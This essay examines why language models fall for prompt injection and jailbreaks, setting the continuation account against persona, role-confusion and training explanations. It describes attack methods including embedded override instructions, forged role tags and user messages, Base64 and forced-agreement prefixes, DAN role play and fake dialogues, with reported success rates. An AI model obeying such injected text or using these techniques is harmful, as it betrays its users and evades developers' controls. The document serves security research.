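# Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy: do language models obey roles or continue text?

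## From text prediction to chat roles

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the model acts on it as though it came from someone entitled to give instructions. Developers defend against this partly by ranking the sources of text. Their own standing instructions come first, the user's requests come second, and anything the model retrieves from outside has no authority. The ranking often fails, and researchers disagree about why, starting with what a language model computes.

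A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. The vocabulary is fixed. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, have 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

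P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If a model assigns 0.1 to the first token of a three-token text, 0.02 to the second given the first, and 0.3 to the third given both, the text has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

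Training begins with a huge body of text, trillions of tokens in the case of gpt-oss. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability P of the token that actually comes next. (Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P over all positions.) The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token. Because it is not yet an assistant, it may answer a question or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

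Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the simplest version, developers collect example conversations, write each one out as a sequence of tokens, and continue training as before. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, says in its developer guide *Chat templates* that chat models are "still just language models that continue a sequence of tokens". Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the high-scoring ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its gpt-oss models step-by-step reasoning and tool use. During post-training, it also taught them to refuse some requests. After reinforcement learning, a model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities also reflect what the graders rewarded, so they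 are no longer estimates of how existing text would continue. "Text predictor" therefore describes a post-trained model less exactly than a base model, and much of the dispute is about how much less.

### A chat as one sequence

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Software called a chat template joins the messages, each labelled with a role, into one string with role tags between them. A role tag is a special token, or in some formats a series of tokens, that marks a stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, goes at the start.

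Suppose a garden centre gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail, and someone asks for a summary of an email from a supplier named Dana. With the tags described in words, and without the assistant's own call to the mailbox, the model receives this:

> (system tag) You help the staff of a garden centre. Keep summaries to one sentence. (end tag) (user tag) Please summarise the latest email from Dana. (end tag) (tool tag) The tulip bulbs will now arrive on Thursday, not Wednesday. Please reply to confirm that somebody will be there to sign for them. (end tag) (assistant tag)

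The model then computes the next token. Hugging Face warns that without the open assistant tag at the end of the prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Dana's email contains an instruction. Nobody is attacking anybody here, but the text can go on in two quite natural ways. The model can report that the delivery has moved and that Dana wants a confirmation. Or it can write the confirmation and, if it has a tool for sending mail, send it. In ordinary text, after all, a reply is a very common thing to find after an email that asks for one. The user wanted a summary, so the report is the right answer. In terms of the formula, the software is sampling from

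P(reply | system prompt, user's request, email)

where all three sources stand on the same side of the bar. The model has no separate input for orders.

The tags are in that sequence as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical introduction to such systems, describes them as "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse". The model has to learn this because the network has no built-in rules about roles. A tag starts out as a list of numbers, just as a word does, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every token draw information from earlier tokens. The rules for which tokens it can draw on depend on position, not role. In gpt-oss, for example, attention is limited to a window of 128 tokens in every other layer and covers the whole preceding sequence in the rest.

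The software that assembles the sequence does some enforcement before the text reaches the model, since an ordinary user of a product cannot write into the system slot. Once the text is inside the model, its effect depends on training alone. Even some of the controls are text. For example, a developer sets how long gpt-oss reasons by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt.

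### How the roles arose

The first developers to build chatbots on language models typed the roles by hand. They wrote a line beginning "User:", then the word "Assistant:", and let the model continue what looked like a script. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating training data, lists the templates of five chat models, one of which, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, still uses typed labels. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a paper on how models acquire reasoning, uses a similar template for a version of Llama 3.1 that had no chat tokens of its own. The template first describes a conversation between a User and an Assistant who thinks before answering, then gives the task, and ends just after "Assistant:" and a marker that opens the thinking. Such templates rely on the model to continue the scene and do not rank the roles.

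In March 2023 OpenAI described a replacement, Chat Markup Language or ChatML, in which reserved tokens separate the messages and each message has a header naming its author. OpenAI wrote that marking the source of each piece of text gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". In the same document, it acknowledged that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, so they gave much more weight to examples in the user's messages.

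Agents, meaning models that operate other software such as a web browser, need an additional tool role for what the software returns. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps must be marked as separate from the answer. The gpt-oss format has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and sorts the assistant's output into channels, one for reasoning, one for tool calls and one for the answer that the user sees. Formats also differ between models. Hugging Face shows two models that share a base model but use different tags, and notes that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong tags.

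### The instruction hierarchy and prompt injection

The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system instructions outrank the user's, and that tool output carries no authority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained a model to follow it. They compared existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, whoever wrote it.

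Under this rule, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction when it fits the higher ones: an assistant that sells cars should switch to Spanish if the customer asks. When the two conflict, as when the customer announces that the assistant is now a gardening helper, the model should respond as if it had never read the lower instruction, or refuse if it cannot do that. Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in web pages and other tool output conflicts with the higher ones, so the model should report Dana's request rather than act on it. The comparison with computers is limited because an operating system blocks a forbidden operation outright, whereas the hierarchy in a language model is a trained tendency that can fail.

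In a prompt injection, the model acts on low-ranking text as if it ranked higher. Wallace and colleagues call the injection direct when the user types it, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate, and indirect when it arrives in third-party material. Indirect injection is more troubling because it often harms the user, who may never see the injected text.

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

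Programs query databases in a language called SQL. An insecure program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a quotation mark in the right place, the quoted value ends early and the database executes the rest of the visitor's text as a command. Applications built on GPT-3 joined strings the same way. Parameterised queries solve the problem for databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never executes the value as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, with one input for the instruction and another for the data, but one OpenAI model already had two such inputs and injections placed in the data still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to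 beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered separate inputs extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

Prompt injection works exactly like SQL injection when a user forges a role tag. If someone types the tag's characters into a message, carelessly written software will convert them into the real tag, which marks a change of speaker. OpenAI's ChatML document warned of this, and Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a similar warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The fix resembles the one for databases, in that the software converts everything a user types into ordinary tokens and never into reserved ones. This blocks forged tags but not Goodside's examples, which used only plain words.

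In other respects the comparison with SQL injection is misleading. David C calls it dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, because it encourages engineers to expect a complete fix. A database engine is designed to treat commands and values differently, but a language model only computes the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of security flaw in which someone without privileges gets a privileged program to use its powers on their behalf. On this view, developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but should not count on eliminating the problem. The point about architecture is sound, but whether training could still make the separation reliable is an empirical question. David C leaves it slightly open, writing that there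 is a "good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) identify a narrower fault. They measured how models represent role tags internally, and argue that models go more by how a text sounds than by how its tag labels it.

### Jailbreaks, and how researchers count successes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of security threats, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison disagrees in a March 2024 post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025), insisting that an attack is a prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text.

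Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur separately or together. An email that gets an assistant to forward the user's sales figures is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the assistant should forward mail when the user asks. A person who wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story is attempting a jailbreak without claiming that the text has more authority than a user's message. The two overlap when a user's message imitates a system prompt, or the assistant's own earlier replies, to get forbidden material; Ye and colleagues count such cases as both. They also overlap in products that keep some safety rules in the system prompt, where overriding the prompt also removes those rules.

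Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on what counts as success. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent whose task was to summarise a web page, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models, and in 26% on the smaller gpt-oss model. Even a low rate is risky when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Willison makes the same complaint about filters that stop 99% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in security.

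It is harder to explain why any of these attacks works, even in a trivial case. In June 2024 a developer was demonstrating a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved release notes containing an example in which a user tells a model to pretend to be a gerbil and the model does so for two replies. The chatbot may have mistaken the instruction in the notes for one from its own user. Another gerbil reply may also have been the most likely continuation of a text that already contained two, which is how the continuation account explains such attacks in general. Or the notes may have changed which character the model was enacting, as the persona account would have it. The incident is consistent with all three explanations, as are many other attacks.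 It is therefore unclear whether a chat model obeys roles or continues a text in which the role tags are one cue among many. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak needs to change the model's persona or only to make the unwanted reply the most likely continuation.

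## The theoretical case: continuation and its rivals

The continuation account begins with how a base model predicts text. The word "Yours" is likely near the end of a letter and unlikely in the middle of a recipe, so a good prediction depends on what kind of document the text comes from. Usually no label gives this away, and the model has only the text so far to go on. Applied to chat models, this observation becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

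1. A base model's prediction amounts to a judgement, based on the text so far, about what kind of document this is and how such documents continue.
2. Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still reaches them in the same way.
3. The system prompt, the role tags, the user's request and any retrieved text therefore all serve as evidence about the document, and enough evidence from one source can outweigh the evidence from another.
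4. An attacker can write text that is much more common in documents where the unwanted reply comes next.
5. Therefore, an attacker can make the unwanted reply the likeliest continuation, without changing the assistant's character and without disguising where the text came from.

In mathematical form, the model's prediction is a mixture:

P(reply | context) = Σₕ P(h | context) × P(reply | h, context)

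Each h is a hypothesis about the document, such as "a transcript in which the assistant does what an email tells it to". The prediction is an average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by how probable each one is given the context. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

P(h | context) ∝ P(h) × P(context | h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h) is the prior, the weight of the hypothesis before the model has read anything. P(context | h) is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis explains the text. With only two hypotheses, the odds after a passage equal the odds before it times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

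In these formulas, a system prompt only adds weight to the hypotheses under which such a prompt would be likely. A command in the instruction hierarchy's sense would instead set the weight of the forbidden hypotheses to zero, and no later text could raise it, because zero times any number is zero.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The garden centre's assistant is summarising an email, and in this transcript it either obeys text embedded in emails or only reports it. After the system prompt and the user's request, the probability that it obeys is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The email contains an instruction that is 30 times as likely to appear in transcripts where the assistant obeys as in those where it only reports. The odds become 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%. Dana's request for a confirmation would hardly change the odds, because such requests are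 about equally common in both kinds of transcript.

Suppose the developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to act on emails, and this line is 10 times more likely in transcripts where the assistant only reports on emails than in ones where it acts on them. The starting odds that the assistant acts on emails fall to 1 to 190, and the same injection raises the probability to only 14%. The line helps, but an attacker can still bring the odds back to even by finding text that is 190 times more likely in transcripts where the assistant acts on emails.

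Weak evidence can also build up. If the hypothesis that the assistant obeys starts at 5%, and each turn of a conversation is twice as likely under it as under the alternative, its probability rises to 10%, 17%, 30% and 46% over the first four turns and reaches 63% at the fifth. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance would work this way.

A constant strength of 2 per turn is probably too generous to the attacker. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave small chat models up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, say, a psychopath would. They then measured the probability that the next answer would match. Each further example added less than the one before, and the results followed the formula

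log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b the starting log odds, γ the strength of the evidence and α the rate at which it weakens. For Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from this formula correlated at 0.98 with data left out of the fitting. If α were 0.5 in the worked example, the crossing would come at the nineteenth turn instead of the fifth. Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the personality, a technique called activation steering. This shifted the log odds by a constant amount, just as a different prior would.

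Those results strongly support the first premise, though they come from questions with two possible answers and are averages over many prompts. A good fit also does not show that a model performs Bayesian inference. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three others on seven chat models and found nearly the same average errors, between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference but do not claim to have proved that the models perform it.

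### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture idea into a theorem. They score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model, before it has read any prompt, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

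(This α is a weight, unrelated to the α in the previous formula.) The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The bad part has some weight, so α is greater than zero.
- The bad part stays bad after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β, on average, to the log odds in its favour.

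Given these, there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

As in the worked example, the attacker starts with log odds of roughly −log 1/α and gains β per sentence. The attack's length grows with log 1/α, so safety training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With these values and ε at 0.1, the formula gives an attack of one to seven sentences.

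A system prompt that encourages good behaviour does not change the outcome. Under some further assumptions, the attack needs roughly 1.5 to 3 more sentences for each sentence in the system prompt, on the estimated values, plus a term that grows more slowly. In a conversation, the model's refusals also lengthen the attack, since they are text that favours P₊. Sampling n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds log n / β sentences to the attack.

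The first assumption rules out almost nothing, because anyone can split a probability distribution into a better and a worse part. The theorem depends mainly on the requirement that the bad part stay bad after every prompt. A model might break a rule in 1% of its sentences, whatever came before. The misbehaviour then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise it above 1%. The theorem does not apply to this model because the model has no part that stays bad. If it had one, even with a tiny weight, long unbroken runs of bad sentences would be far more common than they are. Real chat models respond to context, but safety training could leave them with lapses of this kind, where one bad sentence does not make another more likely.

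Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the formula with a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they fine-tuned to display a bad behaviour such as disagreeableness. Text sampled from the copy pushed the ordinary chat model into the same behaviour within a few sentences, about as fast as the formula predicts, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a chat model, but not that the assumptions hold for every behaviour, since disagreeable remarks are much easier to elicit than instructions for making a weapon.

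People often overstate the theorem. One reader of an online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, commented that the theorem proves a suitable prompt can make any behaviour with a non-zero probability almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another commenter objected that the existence of a harmful input does not make defence hopeless, because every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and security depends on how hard that input is to find. The objection is fair, but judging by the fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, such prompts may not be very hard to find when the attacker can download the model.

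### Later impossibility results

Several papers from 2026 reach pessimistic conclusions about prompt injection without assuming a mixture. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

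½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, the error is 1%. It reaches zero only when there is no overlap.

Some overlap always exists at the model's input, since the word "please" starts out as the same list of numbers in a system prompt and in an email. Deeper in the network, a word's representation also reflects its surroundings, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the overlap persists there, but whether training can remove it is the point in dispute. They set the tags aside partly because an attacker could forge them, which careful software prevents. Their argument that finite training cannot certify a model against the endless ways of encoding a request is harder to rebut. It rules out a guarantee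 but does not show how often attacks would succeed. The result also does not cover designs that enforce the separation, such as having a separate program decide which tools the model may use.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and also make every output safe. The wrapper leaves prompts just inside the safe region unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave unchanged the prompts on the boundary, whose outputs are not strictly safe. With extra assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, some prompts beyond the boundary also remain unsafe. The theorem does not cover systems that can reject a prompt outright, as many practical filters do.

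Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the usual description of the problem as instructions hidden in data. Suppose Dana's email adds that the manager has approved an automatic confirmation. This may be true, or an attacker may be writing from Dana's account. If the assistant sees the same text in both cases, it must send the confirmation with the same probability p. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the assistant wrongly holds back in the honest case with probability 1 − p, so lowering either error rate raises the other by the same amount. The assistant could tell the two cases apart by asking the manager, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable cases will always exist.

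They also tested how effective false context is in an attack. One model wrote and rewrote emails to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message that its user had not authorised. The attack worked in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not been refined this way. The attacking model's most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread, which the assistant treated as the user's own instruction.

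None of these three results depends on the model being a text predictor. A human secretary would face the same dilemma over Dana's email. The results are reasons to doubt that a perfect defence is possible, but they do not support the continuation account over its rivals.

### Persona, role and training: the rival explanations

On the persona account, an attack works by changing which character speaks in the model's reply. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The jailbreak that most obviously fits this account is DAN, a widely shared prompt that tells the model to play an AI without rules. One commenter on the jailbreaking essay also counts long lists of fake examples of compliance and gradual escalation as persona shifts. The commenter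 excludes the sob story about a grandmother who used to recite a forbidden recipe, arguing that the usual assistant is still answering but has been deceived.

Strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply are harder to explain in this way. Marks and colleagues concede that these strings seem in tension with their model, since no character is more likely to help someone who types nonsense. They answer that the strings exploit flaws in the network and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. Attackers find the strings by searching for text that makes the reply open with agreement, and after such an opening, the most likely continuation is that the Assistant keeps complying. This is close to the continuation account, which explains the effect of the opening in the same way but without a character.

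The role confusion account holds that a model could follow the instruction hierarchy faithfully and still obey an email if it mistook the email's words for the user's. Ye and colleagues measure this confusion inside the model with classifiers called role probes, and report that its degree predicts, before the model writes any tokens, whether an attack will succeed. Under the continuation account, by contrast, the model may correctly represent the text as an email and still give the highest probability to a reply that obeys it.

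The remaining rival attributes the weakness to how developers train models. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two ways in which safety training fails, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In one attack, the user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement and then deal with a forbidden request. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, such as starting with a given phrase. After that phrase, a refusal would be very unusual in the text the model learned from. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, 6% when the phrase was only "Hello!", and 3% with no attack. The opening is not forged, since the model writes it on request, but the explanation of what follows is the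 same as in the continuation account.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not decode them. Combining attacks made them more effective. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the cheerful phrase never worked, a list of rules forbidding the usual words of refusal worked on 16% of requests, and Base64 worked on 38%. All three together worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also tests whether attacks that fail alone can succeed when combined.

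The results for Claude v1.3 also bear on the persona account. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other kind of attack succeeded. So a jailbreak can work without asking the model to play a character. We can't tell from success counts whether such jailbreaks change the model's character anyway.

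Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals and call their confirmation indirect. The word "competing" must also be shorthand for the effects of training, because the objectives exist only during training and the model has a single set of probabilities when it replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-failure explanation a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons particular jailbreaks work remain poorly understood.

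One version of this view holds that instruction training itself creates the weakness. A base model that reads a command in an email has no particular tendency to carry it out. Training on a huge number of instructions followed by obedient replies makes obedience what normally follows an instruction, and training on the instruction hierarchy then has to teach exceptions. Wei and colleagues found some support for this in the Base64 results. GPT-4 could follow encoded instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it refused only 66% of harmful requests in Base64, against 94% in plain text. Wolf and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer while making text typical of it stronger evidence. They base this on experiments in which β was about five times smaller for the pretrained Llama than for the chat version.

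### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The second premise, that post-training leaves the mechanism intact, has some mathematical support. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is the size of the penalty, the ideal result is

P_new(reply | prompt) ∝ P_old(reply | prompt) × exp(reward / λ)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward term as the likelihood. Training then resembles having the old model predict a reply, given that the reply received a high score. Marks and colleagues likewise suggest that changes made in training can be seen as conditioning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out how much reward a model can attain at each distance from the old model.

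Arora and colleagues tested a more specific version, in which fine-tuning changes the model's priors over kinds of text but not what it has learned about each kind. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe behaviour a lower prior than the base model did, but enough examples in the prompt brought the behaviour back, as this version predicts. In small models trained from scratch, a little fine-tuning on the preferred kind of text mostly changed the priors. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, also changed what the models had learned about each kind, and all the formulas the researchers tried then fitted less well. The second premise may therefore hold only for light post-training. Many current models undergo far more reinforcement learning than the ones in this experiment.

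The conditioning formula is also weak evidence because it can describe any new model, even one that obeys its roles perfectly, as long as the old model gave every reply a nonzero probability. One can always define the reward as λ × log(P_new / P_old). The claim that post-training is conditioning therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies what form the reward may take.

### A weak and a strong reading

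The continuation account has the same problem. If an attack succeeds, defenders of the account can say that the unwanted reply was the most likely continuation. If it fails, they can say the same of the refusal. Both statements are true of any program that picks its words by probability. The weak reading of the account, that everything a model writes is a continuation of its input, is correct but compatible with a perfect instruction hierarchy.

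On the strong reading, the probabilities still reflect the kinds of document in the pre-training text, and role tags and system prompts are evidence that other text can outweigh. This could be false. If post-training includes millions of transcripts in which emails contain commands and the assistant only reports them, a command in an email may stop being evidence that the assistant will obey. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 from 30, and the probability would stay at 5% however many commands the attacker added. To test the strong reading, researchers need a measure of plausibility that does not depend on whether the attack worked, such as the probability that the base model assigns to the unwanted reply in the same context.

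Even the strong reading overlaps with its rivals, because a hypothesis about the document can be a hypothesis about a character. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the hypothesis that the assistant had a psychopathic personality gained weight, so their result supports the persona account as much as continuation. "The user wrote this passage" can also be a hypothesis, which would bring role confusion into the same formula. The accounts differ on which hypotheses an attack strengthens and on whether training can prevent some replies whatever the evidence. Many real attacks mix the causes. DAN, for example, names a character, gives detailed instructions and dictates how the reply should open. Each prediction in the table therefore assumes an experiment that changes one of these and keeps the others fixed.

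| Account | What an attack does | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, strong reading | Makes the unwanted reply the likeliest way for the text to go on | With character and apparent source fixed, success rises with the probability that the base model gives to the unwanted reply | Success is unrelated to the base model's probabilities, or no amount of contrary text outweighs a role tag |
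| Persona | Changes which character the model enacts | A successful attack also changes answers to unrelated questions about values and identity, and keeping the persona stable blocks it | The model gives the forbidden answer but is otherwise still the usual assistant |
| Role confusion | Makes the model treat text as coming from another source | An internal measure of who seems to be speaking predicts success, even among texts with the same content and tag | The attack works although the model internally attributes the text to its true source |
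| Competing training objectives | Exploits instruction-following where safety training is weaker or absent | Instruction training makes a model more likely than its base model to act on injected text | Base models act on injected text just as often |

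## What models do outside the chat format

A base model only continues text. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It wrote four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models answer questions. They gave six base models 500 math questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or merely continued the text. When the prompt was the bare question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. It and the other Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a template with typed User and Assistant labels. In terms of the mixture formula,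 the template moved weight to documents in which an answer comes next, without changing the models themselves.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, by contrast, answered every question without a template. Adding the conversational template to the bare question lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text. If so, some recent "base models" have already had something like post-training, and comparisons between base and chat models have to allow for this.

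### The transcript hack

The typed scripts behind the first chatbots relied on the same effect. One developer, who calls this the transcript hack, strengthened it with an opening paragraph that introduced the text as a transcript of a conversation between a human and a very intelligent bot that always gives useful answers. The developer found that the hack worked with text-davinci-003 but not with OpenAI's earlier models, and that it now works even with a base model as small as Qwen3-0.6B. Marks and colleagues describe a more elaborate version from 2021, which placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

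The same trick works on chat models when the user's message contains a fake dialogue. In March 2023 the developer asked ChatGPT to think of a number between one and five, and it agreed. The developer's next message contained a dialogue in which the user guessed, the bot said the guess was wrong, the user guessed again, and the bot said this one was right. The message ended by asking whether the user had won. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both confirmed the win, as did ChatGPT-5 and Claude when given the same text in November 2025.

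The invented labels were ordinary words inside a single user message, and the real role tags around it were intact, so software that stops users from forging tags would have made no difference. The model may have confirmed the guess because a confirmation is what follows a correct guess in a transcript (the continuation account), or because it mistook the invented replies for its own (the role confusion account). It may also have been playing along, as a good-natured human might, since ChatGPT had never written a number down and nothing in the conversation contradicted the user's story. When the developer used the same trick to get terrible legal advice from an early ChatGPT, the model soon refused. Forged user messages did work in the email threads that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, where more was at stake.

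### Do base models obey embedded instructions?

If models obey because of instruction training, a base model should ignore commands in the text it processes. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) built a defence, *Jatmo*, on this assumption. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo perform one task, such as summarising product reviews, on harmless inputs, and then fine-tuned a base model on the inputs and outputs, without any instructions. Across seven tasks, the best attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of cases against the fine-tuned models, compared with an average of 87% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

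Stronger attacks succeeded more often against this training method. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) used it to train three models, then attacked them with prompts they had varied and recombined to find weak points. Between 10% and 25% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 100% against a GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the same reviews. The three models still tended to obey words like "append" and "rewrite", which Suri and McCrae trace to tutorials and how-to pages in the pre-training text. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also much larger than the three models and wrote much better summaries, so the difference in attack success is not due to instruction training alone.

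An experiment on ordinary instruction-following helps explain why base models obey at all. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed, so the training data didn't show which response belongs to which instruction. Another language model judged the resulting model against a normally instruction-tuned Llama. The model trained only on responses won 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untouched base model won 2.4%. The results were almost the same for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pre-training.

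Hewitt and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the base model gave to different responses. In 80.4% of cases, it gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model had already learned which response goes with which instruction, but it gave other text, such as another instruction, an even higher probability. Three handwritten rules were enough to change this. They gradually raised the probability of stopping, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words, which brought the base model's win rate to 24.4%.

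These results undermine the premise of *Jatmo*, that models can follow instructions only after instruction training. They also suggest another reason why its models resist injections. After training only on reviews followed by summaries, a model may assign nearly all probability to a summary coming next, and a command buried in a review does little to change that. Models that Hewitt and colleagues trained only to write poems kept writing verse when requests resembled their training data, but could still produce recipes and biographies when requests were very different. An injection surrounded by ordinary reviews still closely resembles *Jatmo*'s training data, so the model may keep summarizing.

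*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version on identical prompts. The system prompt instructed the assistant to discuss only a fictional company's products, and the user's message was designed to make it do something else. Qwen3-4B-Base complied with 65% of the injections and the post-trained Qwen3-4B with 28%. A simple classifier could perfectly separate injections from ordinary questions using only the activity in the first layer of either model, so the attacks were already recognisable before post-training.

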